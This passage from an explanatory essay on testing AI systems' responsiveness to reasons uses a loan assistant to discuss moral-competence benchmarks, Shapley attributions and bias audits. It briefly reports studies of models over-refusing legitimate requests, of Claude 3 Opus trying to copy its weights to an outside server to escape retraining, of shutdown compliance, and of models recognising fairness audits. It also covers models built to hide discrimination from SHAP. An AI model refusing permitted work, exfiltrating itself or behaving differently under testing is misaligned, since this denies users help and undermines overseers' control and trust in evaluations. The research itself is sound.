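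Recognition is hard to measure because asking the assistant about the savings points them out. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about moral tests for language models, which often present scenarios with the relevant features already highlighted. They score five abilities separately: identifying the relevant features, weighting them, assigning moral reasons to them, reaching a coherent judgement, and noticing when more information is needed. The engineers could first ask the assistant to list whatever in the file bears on the decision, then ask about the savings.

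People show a similar gap. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* uses research on autism to question whether moderate responsiveness is enough for responsibility. In one study, only 44% of the autistic participants who correctly answered a stated question about what would have happened otherwise also passed a task that seems to require working out such a possibility unprompted. The figure for the comparison group was 76%. The interview states each hypothetical case explicitly, so an agent may do well in it but miss the same reason when nobody points it out.

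### The same mechanism in a language model

An engineer can keep a model's weights and settings fixed, which nobody can do with a person's state of mind. But she still has to decide which changes would produce a different mechanism.

A new version of the model has different weights and may process the same file differently. It is natural to treat it as a new mechanism, even if the product keeps its name, so the bank would have to repeat the whole set of cases after each update.

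The prompt is harder to classify. The engineers must change it to vary the reasons the model receives, but it also contains the bank's instructions. In the shutdown experiment by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, clearer instructions made Gemini 2.5 Pro comply every time. If those instructions gave the same mechanism a new reason, the original mechanism was already responsive, but if they set up a different mechanism, the result is little evidence about the original one.

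Rerunning the assistant with new random numbers may change the mechanism, even though the weights, the file and the settings stay the same. If the assistant writes out its reasoning, it may work through the bank's criteria on one run and defer to a manager's note on the next. These look like different mechanisms in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, and a thousand runs would average over both. The engineers could keep the opening of the original reasoning and resample only the rest, as Macar and colleagues did. But that opening may already state that the applicant has no savings, which would contradict the altered file.

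What to hold fixed depends on the question. A bank that wants to know how its system treats applicants should hold fixed what it holds fixed in daily use, including the model version, the instructions, the temperature and any hard rules, and vary only what differs between applicants. Someone asking about one refusal should hold fixed the process that produced it, leaving out any hard rule that had no effect on that occasion. If the assistant mistakes an altered file for an audit, the file, like the fire in Mele's example, may start a process that played no part in the original decision.

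### Blind refusal

Current models sometimes behave like the stickler. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models help users get around rules that do not deserve to be followed. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model, wrote 1,290 requests in which a user explains a situation and asks for help doing something a rule forbids. In most of them, the rule clearly does not deserve to be followed, because the authority is illegitimate, the rule is unjust or absurd, someone is applying it unfairly, or the user has a good reason for an exception. One example is a housing policy that discriminates by family status. The rest are controls, in which the rule is just and a competent model should refuse.

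Automated checks removed requests in which a reasonable person could still defend the rule, or in which the user's plan gave the model a separate reason to refuse, such as forgery. The researchers sent the remaining requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, and GPT-5.4 classified the replies without being told which model wrote them.

The models refused 75.4% of the 14,650 requests involving a defective rule. In 57.5% of cases they engaged with the facts that undermined the rule. If both figures cover the same requests, a model engaged with the case against the rule and still refused in at least about a third of them. Pattison and colleagues conclude that the models' refusals are decoupled from their ability to reason about whether a rule is legitimate. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the models were receptive to reasons but not very reactive to them.

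Measuring how much the defects influenced the models requires comparing the 75.4% figure with the refusal rate for the just rules. If that rate were 95%, the defects would have lowered refusals by about 20 points. If it were 75%, they would have made almost no difference, however much the replies discussed them.

A more charitable reading is that the models refuse because they have only the user's word that the rule is unfair. A cautious assistant could recognise that the facts as described would justify breaking the rule, but refuse because it doubted that they were complete. To test this, researchers could attach evidence to the request, such as a court ruling against the housing policy. A sharp fall in refusals would indicate that the models had been responding to uncertainty, while no change would justify the label "blind". Researchers could also ask for the same practical help without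 mentioning a rule, to check whether the models were reacting to the language of evasion, as some models react to the word "kill".

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar reports an informal observation from his early research for the study. OpenAI's Codex flatly refused his questions about getting around bad rules, while Anthropic's Claude was reluctant, explained its concerns, and helped look for examples once he had answered them. If that difference is typical, Claude is more reactive to reasons than Codex, though an exchange with one user is weak evidence.

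### Performance and competence

Lazar separates analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from practical competence, the disposition to act on them. A person can have either without the other, since they may know what is right and not do it, or do what is right without being able to explain why.

Haas and colleagues draw a different distinction in a 2026 paper in *Nature*, summarised by Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026). Moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Haas and colleagues start from Noam Chomsky's contrast between a speaker's knowledge of a language and the speaker's use of it.

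Haas and colleagues identify the main obstacle as the facsimile problem, in which a model can produce the right answers by a process that does not resemble the moral reasoning they appear to reflect. They recommend tests that would expose such a process. For the loan assistant, that would mean looking for files on which a good lender and an imitation of one would disagree. Passing such tests would support the claim that the assistant generally decides on a good basis, but a competent system can still make a particular decision on a bad one.

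Henselmans and colleagues built a test that closely resembles Fischer and Ravizza's interview. Nine models gave open-ended verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas with no clear answer. A judge model identified the type of argument each used, such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule, and asked the questions that arguments of that type invite. Two judge models then scored the replies. The models generally defended themselves well, and defended the reasoning they wrote before the verdict better than the justification they gave afterwards.

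For each model, the justification used a different type of argument from the reasoning on at least 20% of the dilemmas. This gives good grounds to doubt a stated reason, although for two of the models the researchers had only the provider's summary of the reasoning, which may have changed the argument. The test also covers only recognition and argument, because the researchers didn't vary the facts of a dilemma to see whether the verdict changed.

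### Verdicts on current systems

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that models recognise reasons better than recent work suggests. An earlier benchmark scored models' essays on moral dilemmas against philosophers' checklists of considerations. Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write checklists too. On 100 cases, the checklists of three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of what the philosophers listed, while their essays covered 68.2% to 71.9%.

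That fits the difference between prompted and unprompted recognition, but the checklists may be too easy. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, scored 86.2%, more than Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A measure that ranks the smaller model higher probably reflects familiarity with the considerations people usually raise, so it gives little evidence of regular receptivity, which also requires recognising how strong each reason is. Zhu and Lazar cite other work in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

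*Against Coercion* argues that current models are somewhat responsive to reasons because they balance instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, which often conflict. An assistant asked to judge a friend's mediocre novel, for example, has to find a compromise that no fixed rule supplies. The paper also cites an experiment with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model. In one setting, the model tried to copy its own weights to an outside server in 35% to 80% of runs, but in only 0.5% of runs when it had no information about a new training objective that conflicted with its values. The experiment is stronger evidence than the balancing of instructions, because the researchers changed a consideration and the behavior changed with it.

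However, *Against Coercion* takes weak responsiveness to be sufficient, a view Fischer and Ravizza rejected because of cases like the *Ham on Rye* thief. One large change in behavior does not show an understandable pattern. To establish moderate responsiveness, researchers would have to vary the threat to the model's values by degrees, add reasons against copying the weights, and check that the model's judgements of those reasons made sense together. *Against Coercion* also describes developers rewriting a model's values as a kind of manipulation. If that is right, it raises a problem for Fischer and Ravizza's other condition, that the mechanism be the agent's own.

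Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, asks whether a system without any experiences could respond to moral reasons. She divides the capacity into three abilities:

- noticing morally relevant features, for example that a shortcut home would injure a bystander
- treating such a feature as a reason, here as counting against the shortcut
- adjusting the decision to the reasons, so that different reasons would have led to a different action

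Semler argues that none of these abilities requires consciousness. A person can learn that someone is in pain by being told, and can weigh that fact without feeling anything. The philosopher Carissa Véliz holds that algorithms cannot respond to reasons because they are not sentient, and that a moral agent has to "feel the pull" of moral reasons. Semler replies that people often reason well when they feel no such pull, and that feelings sometimes mislead them. Her conclusion is about what is possible. She denies that simple chatbots are moral agents, and expects these abilities to be difficult to build into AI systems.

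Her third ability involves weighing competing reasons and letting them guide the decision, so it is more demanding than weak reactivity. The stickler would do badly on it. Behavioral tests have the most trouble establishing her second ability, as the reworded lines showed.

Other sceptics do not rely on consciousness. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* concludes that current models lack moral competence if the term is reserved for agents capable of evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) argues that agents built on language models lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment, and proposes measuring competence by structural conditions rather than by comparison with human judgements. Keshet thinks that statistical systems cannot have reasons-responsive control, and so would presumably reject any such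 test.

These verdicts rest on different standards, so they conflict less than they seem to. Current models meet the weak standard in some settings. They often recognise relevant reasons when asked, but the refusal study suggests that they act on those reasons much less reliably. Whether any model meets Fischer and Ravizza's moderate standard is still an open question, because testing it would require graded sets of reasons, with recognition and action scored on the same cases.

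## How much each reason weighed

An applicant who accepts that her missed payments and her debt both counted against her may still ask how much each one counted. The but-for test assigns five percentage points to each, although together they raised the chance of refusal by 85 points, from 10% to 95%. The usual way to divide such an increase between reasons comes from game theory.

### Dividing up the 85 points

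In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. If the members join one at a time, each one raises the earnings by an amount that may depend on who has already joined. A member's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over every possible joining order. For the loan file, the considerations are the members and the chance of a refusal replaces the earnings.

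If there are N considerations, and v(S) is the chance of a refusal when the file shows only the considerations in the set S, then the Shapley value of consideration i is

φᵢ = (1/N!) × Σ [v(those before i, plus i) − v(those before i)]

where the sum runs over all N! orders. With two considerations there are only two orders.

| Order | Missed payments add | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments first | 80 (from 10% to 90%) | 5 (from 90% to 95%) |
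| Debt first | 5 (from 90% to 95%) | 80 (from 10% to 90%) |
| Average | 42.5 | 42.5 |

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list the axioms behind this division. The shares must add up to the whole, here 85 points, and

- two considerations that always add the same amount get equal shares (symmetry)
- a consideration that never adds anything gets zero (dummy)
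- if we add two games together, each member's share in the combined game is the sum of its shares in the two (additivity)

No other division meets all of these conditions. Ten considerations can be arranged in about 3.6 million orders, but they produce only 1,024 versions of the file, so the engineers could compute the shares exactly. For longer files, they would sample orders at random.

The Shapley value, unlike the but-for test, gives credit to both reasons. But the equal split is partly a convention. Each reason adds 80 points alone, and the interaction between them is −75 points. The formula gives each reason its own 80 points plus half of the interaction, or 42.5 points. The shares are therefore the same for the weigher and the stopper, although the stopper usually acts on only one of the problems.

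### Two rules with the same scores

The difficulty is easiest to see when chance plays no part in the decision. One assistant declines if either problem is present, and another declines only if both are. The applicant has both problems, so both assistants decline.

| | Decline if either is present | Decline only if both are present |
|---|---|---|
| Result of removing only the missed payments | Still declined | Approved |
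| Shapley value of the missed payments | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Degree of responsibility of the missed payments | 1/2 | 1 |

The problem added first changes the decision under the first rule, and the problem added last changes it under the second. Each problem is first in one order and last in the other, so its Shapley value is one half under both rules. Yet a clean payment record would have got the applicant a loan under the second rule but not under the first.

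The last row of the table does distinguish the rules. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility of a cause as

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other facts we would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Anything that isn't a cause gets zero. Under the first rule, we have to remove the debt before the missed payments make a difference, so k is 1. Under the second, k is 0. In Chockler and Halpern's example of an election won 11–0, five other people would have to switch before one person's vote mattered, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six has a responsibility of 1. These numbers don't add up to a fixed total, so they are not shares of anything.

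The definition can also account for backups such as the bank's hard rule. If the equations include whether the rule acted on the first applicant's file, the missed payments have a responsibility of 1 and the debt has a responsibility of 0. Shapley values calculated from the files and final recommendations would give each of them 1/2. We get the figure of 1 only by imagining that the rule fails to act on a file it would always catch. Chockler and Halpern let us exclude such unreasonable situations, which would lower the figure to 1/2, but the debt's responsibility would still be 0.

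An engineer who doesn't know whether the debt was a backup or a second active reason can average each reason's responsibility over the two possibilities. If she thinks them equally likely, the missed payments have an expected responsibility of 3/4 and the debt 1/4. Chockler and Halpern define blame as a similar average, taken over what an agent believed before acting.

People's judgements seem to follow something like this measure. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research in the social sciences, describes an experiment in which groups played a triangle-counting game. A modified version of Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted people's assignments of responsibility better than a simple counterfactual model did. For the clerk, the main drawback is that the measure counts changes without regard to their size, so a consideration that barely tipped a verdict gets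 a value of 1, the same as a consideration that settled it by a wide margin.

### What replaces an absent consideration

The 42.5 points come from comparing the applicant with someone who has neither problem. SHAP, a popular program that approximates Shapley values to explain the outputs of machine-learning models, normally compares a case with the average over a set of data. Suppose that 20% of the bank's applicants have missed payments and 50% have high debt, and that the two are unrelated. The engineers now replace a consideration with its value for a randomly chosen applicant instead of removing it. The average chance of a refusal is then 58.5%, and the first applicant's file raises it by 36.5 points, of which 19 go to the missed payments and 17.5 to the debt. The assistant is the same as before and treats the two problems alike, so the missed payments get more points only because fewer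 applicants have them.

The baseline, or the case used for comparison, determines which contrast a score explains. Kumar and colleagues interpret SHAP's scores as explaining why the model gave this output rather than the average one. They point out that there may be no case with the average output, and none of the four files has the average 58.5% chance of refusal. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) notes that researchers had already found that valuing the sets differently changes the scores. So an engineer who reports a score should also report the baseline. The baseline an applicant would care about is usually a clean file.

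When considerations are correlated, there is another choice to make. Imagine an assistant that declines everyone with high debt, approves everyone else and ignores the postcode. Half of all applicants have high debt, but in one district, home to half of the applicants, the figure is 80%. An applicant from that district has high debt, and the assistant declines her. There are two ways to fill in her debt when only her postcode is known:

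- The conditional version draws it from people who share her postcode. Knowing the postcode then raises the expected chance of refusal from 50% to 80%. The postcode gets 15 points and the debt 35.
- The interventional version draws it from all applicants. The postcode gets nothing and the debt gets 50.

Kumar and colleagues report that some researchers welcome the first result because it can expose a proxy, while others find it paradoxical to credit a feature that doesn't affect the output. The interventional version is better for finding which reason moved the assistant, because an assistant that ignores the postcode can't have been moved by it.

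But the interventional version creates unrealistic cases, such as a clean payment record beside two late fees, and the scores then depend on how the model handles inputs unlike those it was trained on. Kumar and colleagues describe how Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this in 2020 by building models that discriminated on realistic cases but behaved fairly on the artificial ones that a common version of SHAP uses, so that the explanations hid the discrimination.

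Duplicate information also shifts the scores. Suppose the first applicant's file also lists late fees, and the assistant learns about the missed payments equally well from either line. By Kumar and colleagues' calculation for duplicated features, the two payment lines get 27.5 points each, and the debt's score falls from 42.5 to 30. The payment record now seems to account for 55 of the 85 points, only because the file mentions it twice.

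### What the scores can hide

Many people use SHAP to answer questions about what would happen if something changed, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's chance of a loan. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked how well that works. Their theorem covers SHAP and every other method that satisfies two conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the output and the baseline average, and if a model adds up separate effects, each feature's score must depend only on that feature's effect.

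For models as flexible as neural networks, they proved that

(rate of correct answers if the first behavior holds) + (rate if the second holds) ≤ 1

where each rate is for the least favourable model. Tossing a coin also gives 1. The proof shows that for any behavior near the applicant's case, and any score, some model has both. The scores depend partly on what the model does far away, at the baseline, and one can adjust that part of the model to produce whatever score one likes. The two rules for declining are a small example of the same problem, since the scores are equal and the effects of removing the missed payments are opposite.

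Because a theorem about the least favourable model might not matter for the models people actually train, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on real tables of data and on images. SHAP performed close to guessing on both. Some simpler methods, such as measuring how the output responds to a tiny change in the input, did better on the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on the images. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times, as the bank's engineers do when they edit a file and rerun it.

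Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) raise a different objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, where they found cases in which irrelevant features got higher Shapley values than relevant ones. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that this mismatch can happen with any number of yes/no features. Huang and Marques-Silva also found that SHAP's figures almost never matched the exact Shapley values and rarely ranked the features in the same order.

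*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives a two-feature example of how this happens. The version below describes an assistant and uses loan figures instead of the original ones.

| What the file shows | Chance of "decline" (invented) |
|---|---|
| Missed payments and high debt | 60% |
| Missed payments only | 60% |
| High debt only | 80% |
| Neither | 0% |

For someone with missed payments, the debt makes no difference. But if every kind of file is equally common, then for the applicant with both problems, the missed payments have a Shapley value of zero and the debt has one of 10 points. Learning of the missed payments raises the expected chance by 10 points if it comes before learning of the debt and lowers it by 10 if it comes after, so the two effects average to zero. A defender of SHAP could say that the debt matters to this assistant in general, but that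 doesn't help explain this applicant's result.

Marques-Silva and colleagues blame the way SHAP values each set of features, not Shapley's formula. They instead give a set a value of 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. The missed payments then get all the credit and the debt gets none. On ten tabular datasets and one of handwritten digits, the new rankings bore almost no relation to SHAP's. However, under both of the simple rules for declining, the new method still gives each problem half the credit, so its scores don't show whether the refusal depended on the missed payments.

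*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof starts from the fact that equally good models can rank the same features differently. If a bank replaced its model with an equally accurate one, the debt and the missed payments might swap places in the ranking.

### Scores for language models

Researchers now apply these ideas to the text that language models read and write. *TokenShapley* (2025), for example, assigns Shapley values to tokens in the context given to a model. Showing that such scores are right is harder, and recent work mostly does this by altering the text.

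*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) identifies the sentences in a prompt that account for a sentence in the reply. To check the selection, the researchers prompt the model with only those sentences, and then with only the rest of the prompt. Another model judges whether the original sentence still follows from each new reply. If the selection is good, the sentence should follow from the first reply but not the second. The faithfulness gap is the difference between the two results.

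This check fails when either of two reasons is enough on its own to produce the verdict. Suppose a method correctly identifies the missed payments as the line on which the stopper based its verdict. The assistant declines 90% of the time when it sees only that line, and still declines 90% of the time when that line is removed. The gap is zero, so the check would count the method's correct answer as a failure.

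*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents a method that traces influence through a model's written reasoning. It tests the method on small Llama and Qwen models by deleting sentences and measuring how quickly the output changes. On two sets of questions, the method beat a simpler one in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average, and by 16% on mathematics problems. These results only compare the two methods and don't measure how accurate the better one is.

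*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) makes a more direct check on 116 features inside a language model, comparing each feature's SHAP score with the effect of artificially strengthening or weakening that feature. The size of the score correlated modestly with the size of the effect, at 0.26 in one version of the experiment and 0.28 in another. SHAP predicted the direction of the effect no better than chance, while a simpler set of weights reached 0.41. This is a serious weakness for studying reasons, because the direction distinguishes a reason for declining from a reason against it.

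*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives two conditions for a faithful score. The score must predict the effects of a specified family of alterations to within a stated margin, and the model must have been trained on such alterations. The second condition deals with unrealistic inputs, because a model trained on many files with hidden lines should handle them sensibly. It requires control over training, which the bank probably doesn't have. The Shapley values for the loan table fail the first condition. They predict the effect of removing both problems exactly, but they predict a drop of 42.5 points from removing one, when the true drop is 5.

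### Whether the weights of reasons add up

Many philosophers doubt that each reason has a fixed weight and that a decision follows the sum. Jonathan Dancy defends holism, the view that a consideration can favour something in one context and count against it in another. An object's looking red is normally a reason to think it is red, but if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to think the object is blue. Similarly, a large recent deposit may count in an applicant's favour, but against her if the file shows that she borrowed it. The Shapley value averages over contexts, so it could give a score near zero to a deposit that matters in every file.

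John McDowell suggested that some considerations silence others instead of outweighing them. On this view, when an honest person could profit by cheating, the profit gives her no reason at all to cheat. A note that the bank recorded the missed payments in error seems to silence them in this way. Suppose the chance of a refusal is 90% with the missed payments alone, 15% with both the missed payments and the note, and 10% with the note alone or with neither. The missed payments then get a Shapley value of 42.5 points, the same as for the first applicant, even though the note removes nearly all of their effect.

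The system could produce the same four rates for an applicant whose savings outweigh her missed payments. The engineers can tell the cases apart by changing the two missed payments to six. Refusals should rise if the savings outweighed the missed payments, but the number shouldn't matter if the payments were recorded in error.

### Reasons that were outweighed

Philosophers disagree about whether a con-reason, such as the considerate neighbour's dislike of noise, can help explain the choice it failed to prevent, and this has become a dispute about Davidson's causal theory.

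Payton (2014), in *Con-Reasons and the Causal Theory of Action*, answers a challenge from David-Hillel Ruben. Ruben adapted the story of Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally attractive piles of hay. In his version, the ass sees that one pile is much better and goes straight to it. The other pile carries some weight with the ass, but without it the ass would have made the same choice at the same moment and in the same way. On a causal theory, the attraction of the second pile has to cause something, and it doesn't seem to cause the choice. It might cause regret later, but that wouldn't explain how it bore on the choice. Ruben adds Davidson's remark that if reasons are causes, it is natural to think that "the strongest reasons are the strongest causes", which makes the weaker reason's role even harder to explain.

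Payton replies that a causal theory isn't committed to Davidson's remark, just as the fact that bachelors are males doesn't imply that the tidiest bachelors are the tidiest males. He also doubts that Ruben's case is possible. If the ass considered both piles, considering the second took time, so the ass would have chosen sooner without it. If the ass didn't consider the second pile, we need some other ground for saying that the pile carried weight. Payton's is that the ass would have hesitated or gone the other way if the second pile had been more attractive or the first less so. This is evidence that the second pile mattered to the choice, and equally good evidence that it was among the causes.

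So testing an outweighed reason means varying its strength as well as removing it. The stickler shows why Payton limits the test to fairly moderate changes. The stickler responds to savings worth twice the loan, but it would be wrong to infer that savings worth half the loan had counted for something.

Timing doesn't help with an assistant that gives its verdict in one word, because the assistant does much the same computation whatever the file's contents mean. But its probabilities can reveal a con-reason that never changes the verdict. Suppose another applicant's file shows missed payments, high debt and ten years in the same job, and the assistant declines her 95% of the time. With the job removed from her file, it declines her 97% of the time. At temperature zero it declines her either way, so a but-for test finds that the job had no effect. But the job lowered the odds of a refusal from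 about 32 to 1 to 19 to 1. If longer employment lowers them further, the engineers have good evidence that the assistant counted her job in her favour and declined her anyway.

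## Tests for discriminatory reasons

Some considerations, such as a loan applicant's race or sex, should carry no weight at all. Researchers usually test for this by changing the group the applicant appears to belong to, often through the name, and checking whether the recommendation changes when the rest of the file stays the same. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious résumés with White-sounding names drew 50% more calls from employers than those with Black-sounding names. Researchers now run similar tests on language models.

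### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different group. Let A be her group, X the other recorded facts about her, U the background factors nobody recorded, and Ŷ the system's decision. The system is counterfactually fair if, for every person with X = x and A = a,

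P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every decision y and every other group a′. The left side is the chance of decision y for the person as she is. The right side is the chance of the same decision for the same person if her group had been a′. Calculating it takes a causal model, a set of equations for how group and background factors produce the recorded facts, and three steps:

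1. Infer the background factors from her actual group and record.
2. Set her group to a′.
3. Recompute every fact that depends on group, and then the decision.

Only facts that do not depend on group stay fixed. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes the definition as keeping "all other attributes" equal, but that is the simple swap, a different test.

An example from Kusner and colleagues shows how the two tests can give different results. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose a driver's liking for red, X, equals A + U, where A is 1 for members of that group and 0 for others, and U is aggressiveness. A member with U = 2 has X = 3. If she had belonged to the other group, X would have been 2. An insurer could use either of two rules to score her risk.

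| Rule | Her score | Score if only the group label changes | Score if her liking for red changes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| X − A | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The first rule doesn't use her group, so it passes the simple swap, but it charges her for a taste that comes with the group. The second rule uses the group label to correct for that taste, so it fails the swap but is counterfactually fair. That correction may be illegal. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of loan pricing at an American financial technology company, found that including race and gender in the model could narrow the gaps between groups, but notes that doing so would be disparate treatment, which fair-lending law prohibits.

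Path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness count only some effects of group as unfair. Chiappa (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, treats a decision as fair if it would have been the same had the person's group differed along the unfair routes only. In the 1970s, for example, the University of California, Berkeley, rejected women more often than men, and women had applied to more competitive departments. Someone who considers choice of department an acceptable route would ask whether a rejected woman would still have been rejected had she been a man applying to the same department. If every route counts as unfair, the definition is equivalent to counterfactual fairness (*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, 2022).

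On the loan file, a simple swap changes only the name. A counterfactual fairness test also changes the postcode, the debt and the missed payments, to the extent that they depend on the applicant's group. A path-specific test might change the name and the postcode but keep the missed payments. That choice depends on whether the bank considers a payment record a fair basis for lending whatever caused it, which experiments on the assistant can't settle.

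### Audits in hiring

Most audits of language models use the simple swap. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of job candidates, matched to real American job postings. The two candidates in a pair differed only in name, and the model answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview, at temperature zero. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, more than the 1.6 points a large field experiment had found among human employers. Every later model showed either no significant gap or one in favour of Black names, up to 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

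These averages hide opposing effects that partly cancel out. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. The 3.01-point gap implies that it favoured the candidate with the Black name in about 2,180 of those pairs and the candidate with the White name in about 1,460. Kusner and colleagues warned that the average effect can be zero even when a system harms half of the people and favours the other half. But some of the 15% may come from the particular names used rather than from race. Swapping one name for another from the same group would show how much.

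Test results also depend on the setting. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested commercial and open models on real résumés, always with an instruction not to discriminate. With a bare prompt, racial and gender gaps in interview rates were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6% to 9% when they answered yes or no. Across all the settings, gaps reached 12%, always favouring Black over White and female over male candidates.

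Asking the commercial models to reason first removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gap, but deleting that language left the gap about the same size. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), however, found that inclusive language in a job posting could lead models to favour non-White candidates, while language about cultural fit could lead them to penalise the same candidates.

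Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They combined 12 profiles in each field with 40 names and made 40,726 requests for ratings, yes/no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for multiple testing. In the rankings, the advantage of being listed first was at least as large as any demographic effect they measured.

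Vohra and Ravikiran also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to check what their test could detect. It reliably recovered large disparities, but not ones as small as those in dispute. For rankings in lending and triage, it could not rule out a penalty of the size that earlier work had reported. The models may also have recognized that they were being tested. When asked about the purpose of a request that compared near-identical candidates, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Because this recognition could act as a fink, the rankings relied on sets of candidates who also differed in quality, which the models rarely identified as audits without prompting.

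### Audits in lending and medicine

The experiment closest to the loan assistant case is in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* by Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two researchers at the Bank of England. They gave Google's Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair matched in income, credit score and other details, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. Approval rates did not differ, but the model's internal activations for the two kinds of name grew further apart from layer to layer.

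The researchers took the average difference between them, multiplied it by up to 40, and added it to the activations. At some middle layers, this reversed nearly all the decisions in one direction but had little effect in the other. A model that reverses its decisions under such an edit could act on race, but this doesn't show that race moved any ordinary decision, because the edits were far larger than the difference a name makes. *Beyond the Name* (2026) makes the same distinction for résumés without names, where a model may be able to infer a candidate's ethnic background from the text without it affecting the hiring decision.

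The results of medical audits conflict more. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes an audit by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each. The models' recommendations differed by race, housing status, income and LGBTQIA+ identity in ways that were not medically justified. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) reports that the audit covered 1.7 million outputs.

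Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested six models on 150 questions from a medical exam. They added a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to the start of each question, using six combinations of race and sex, and compared the answers with those to the original questions. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

That figure is hard to interpret. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, and the researchers did not report how often an answer changed when they repeated the same question. Other work suggests that random variation between runs could account for much of the effect. In a study of clinical decisions by six models, rerunning the same prompt changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of the decisions. Some of the alterations were also badly made. One altered question described a 45-year-old white male who "presents with a 25-year-old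 woman comes to the physician". The change rates listed for each model average 36%, and the researchers did not explain why this differs from the reported figure.

Young and Matthews (2026) cite that study of reruns in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* and dealt with chance more carefully. They described patients in pain under eight identities (four races and two sexes) and compared the others with a White man, using the same case and random seed. They also measured how often the models changed their answers when the case and identity stayed the same. In their larger study, 24 configurations of 17 models assessed 56 cases. None of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction, and the differences in rated pain were all smaller than one point on a scale of 0 to 10.

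The results for opioids were less precise. The smaller study, with four models, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Results varied much more between systems than between patients. The same White man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

### Whether the explanations mentioned the group

Gao and colleagues, Vohra and Ravikiran, and Tripathy and Buckmann all asked for a single word, letter or number, so there were no explanations to check. Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for mentions of race or gender, by keyword and with GPT-4o, in settings where the gaps were significant, and found none. They then looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision had flipped with the candidate's apparent group, and again its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. The same pattern appeared in the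 planted-hint experiments, but race and gender matter far more than a planted hint.

The medical evidence is less clear. Purkayastha and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare the explanations, and it raised 3,128 flags for stereotyped reasoning, which no clinician checked. A flag also doesn't mean that an explanation cited race or sex. In one case, GPT-4o mini flagged a tumour diagnosis as "implicitly" reflecting the fact that the patient was a white man, which looks like its own inference from the answer.

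### Why a null result does not clear the assistant

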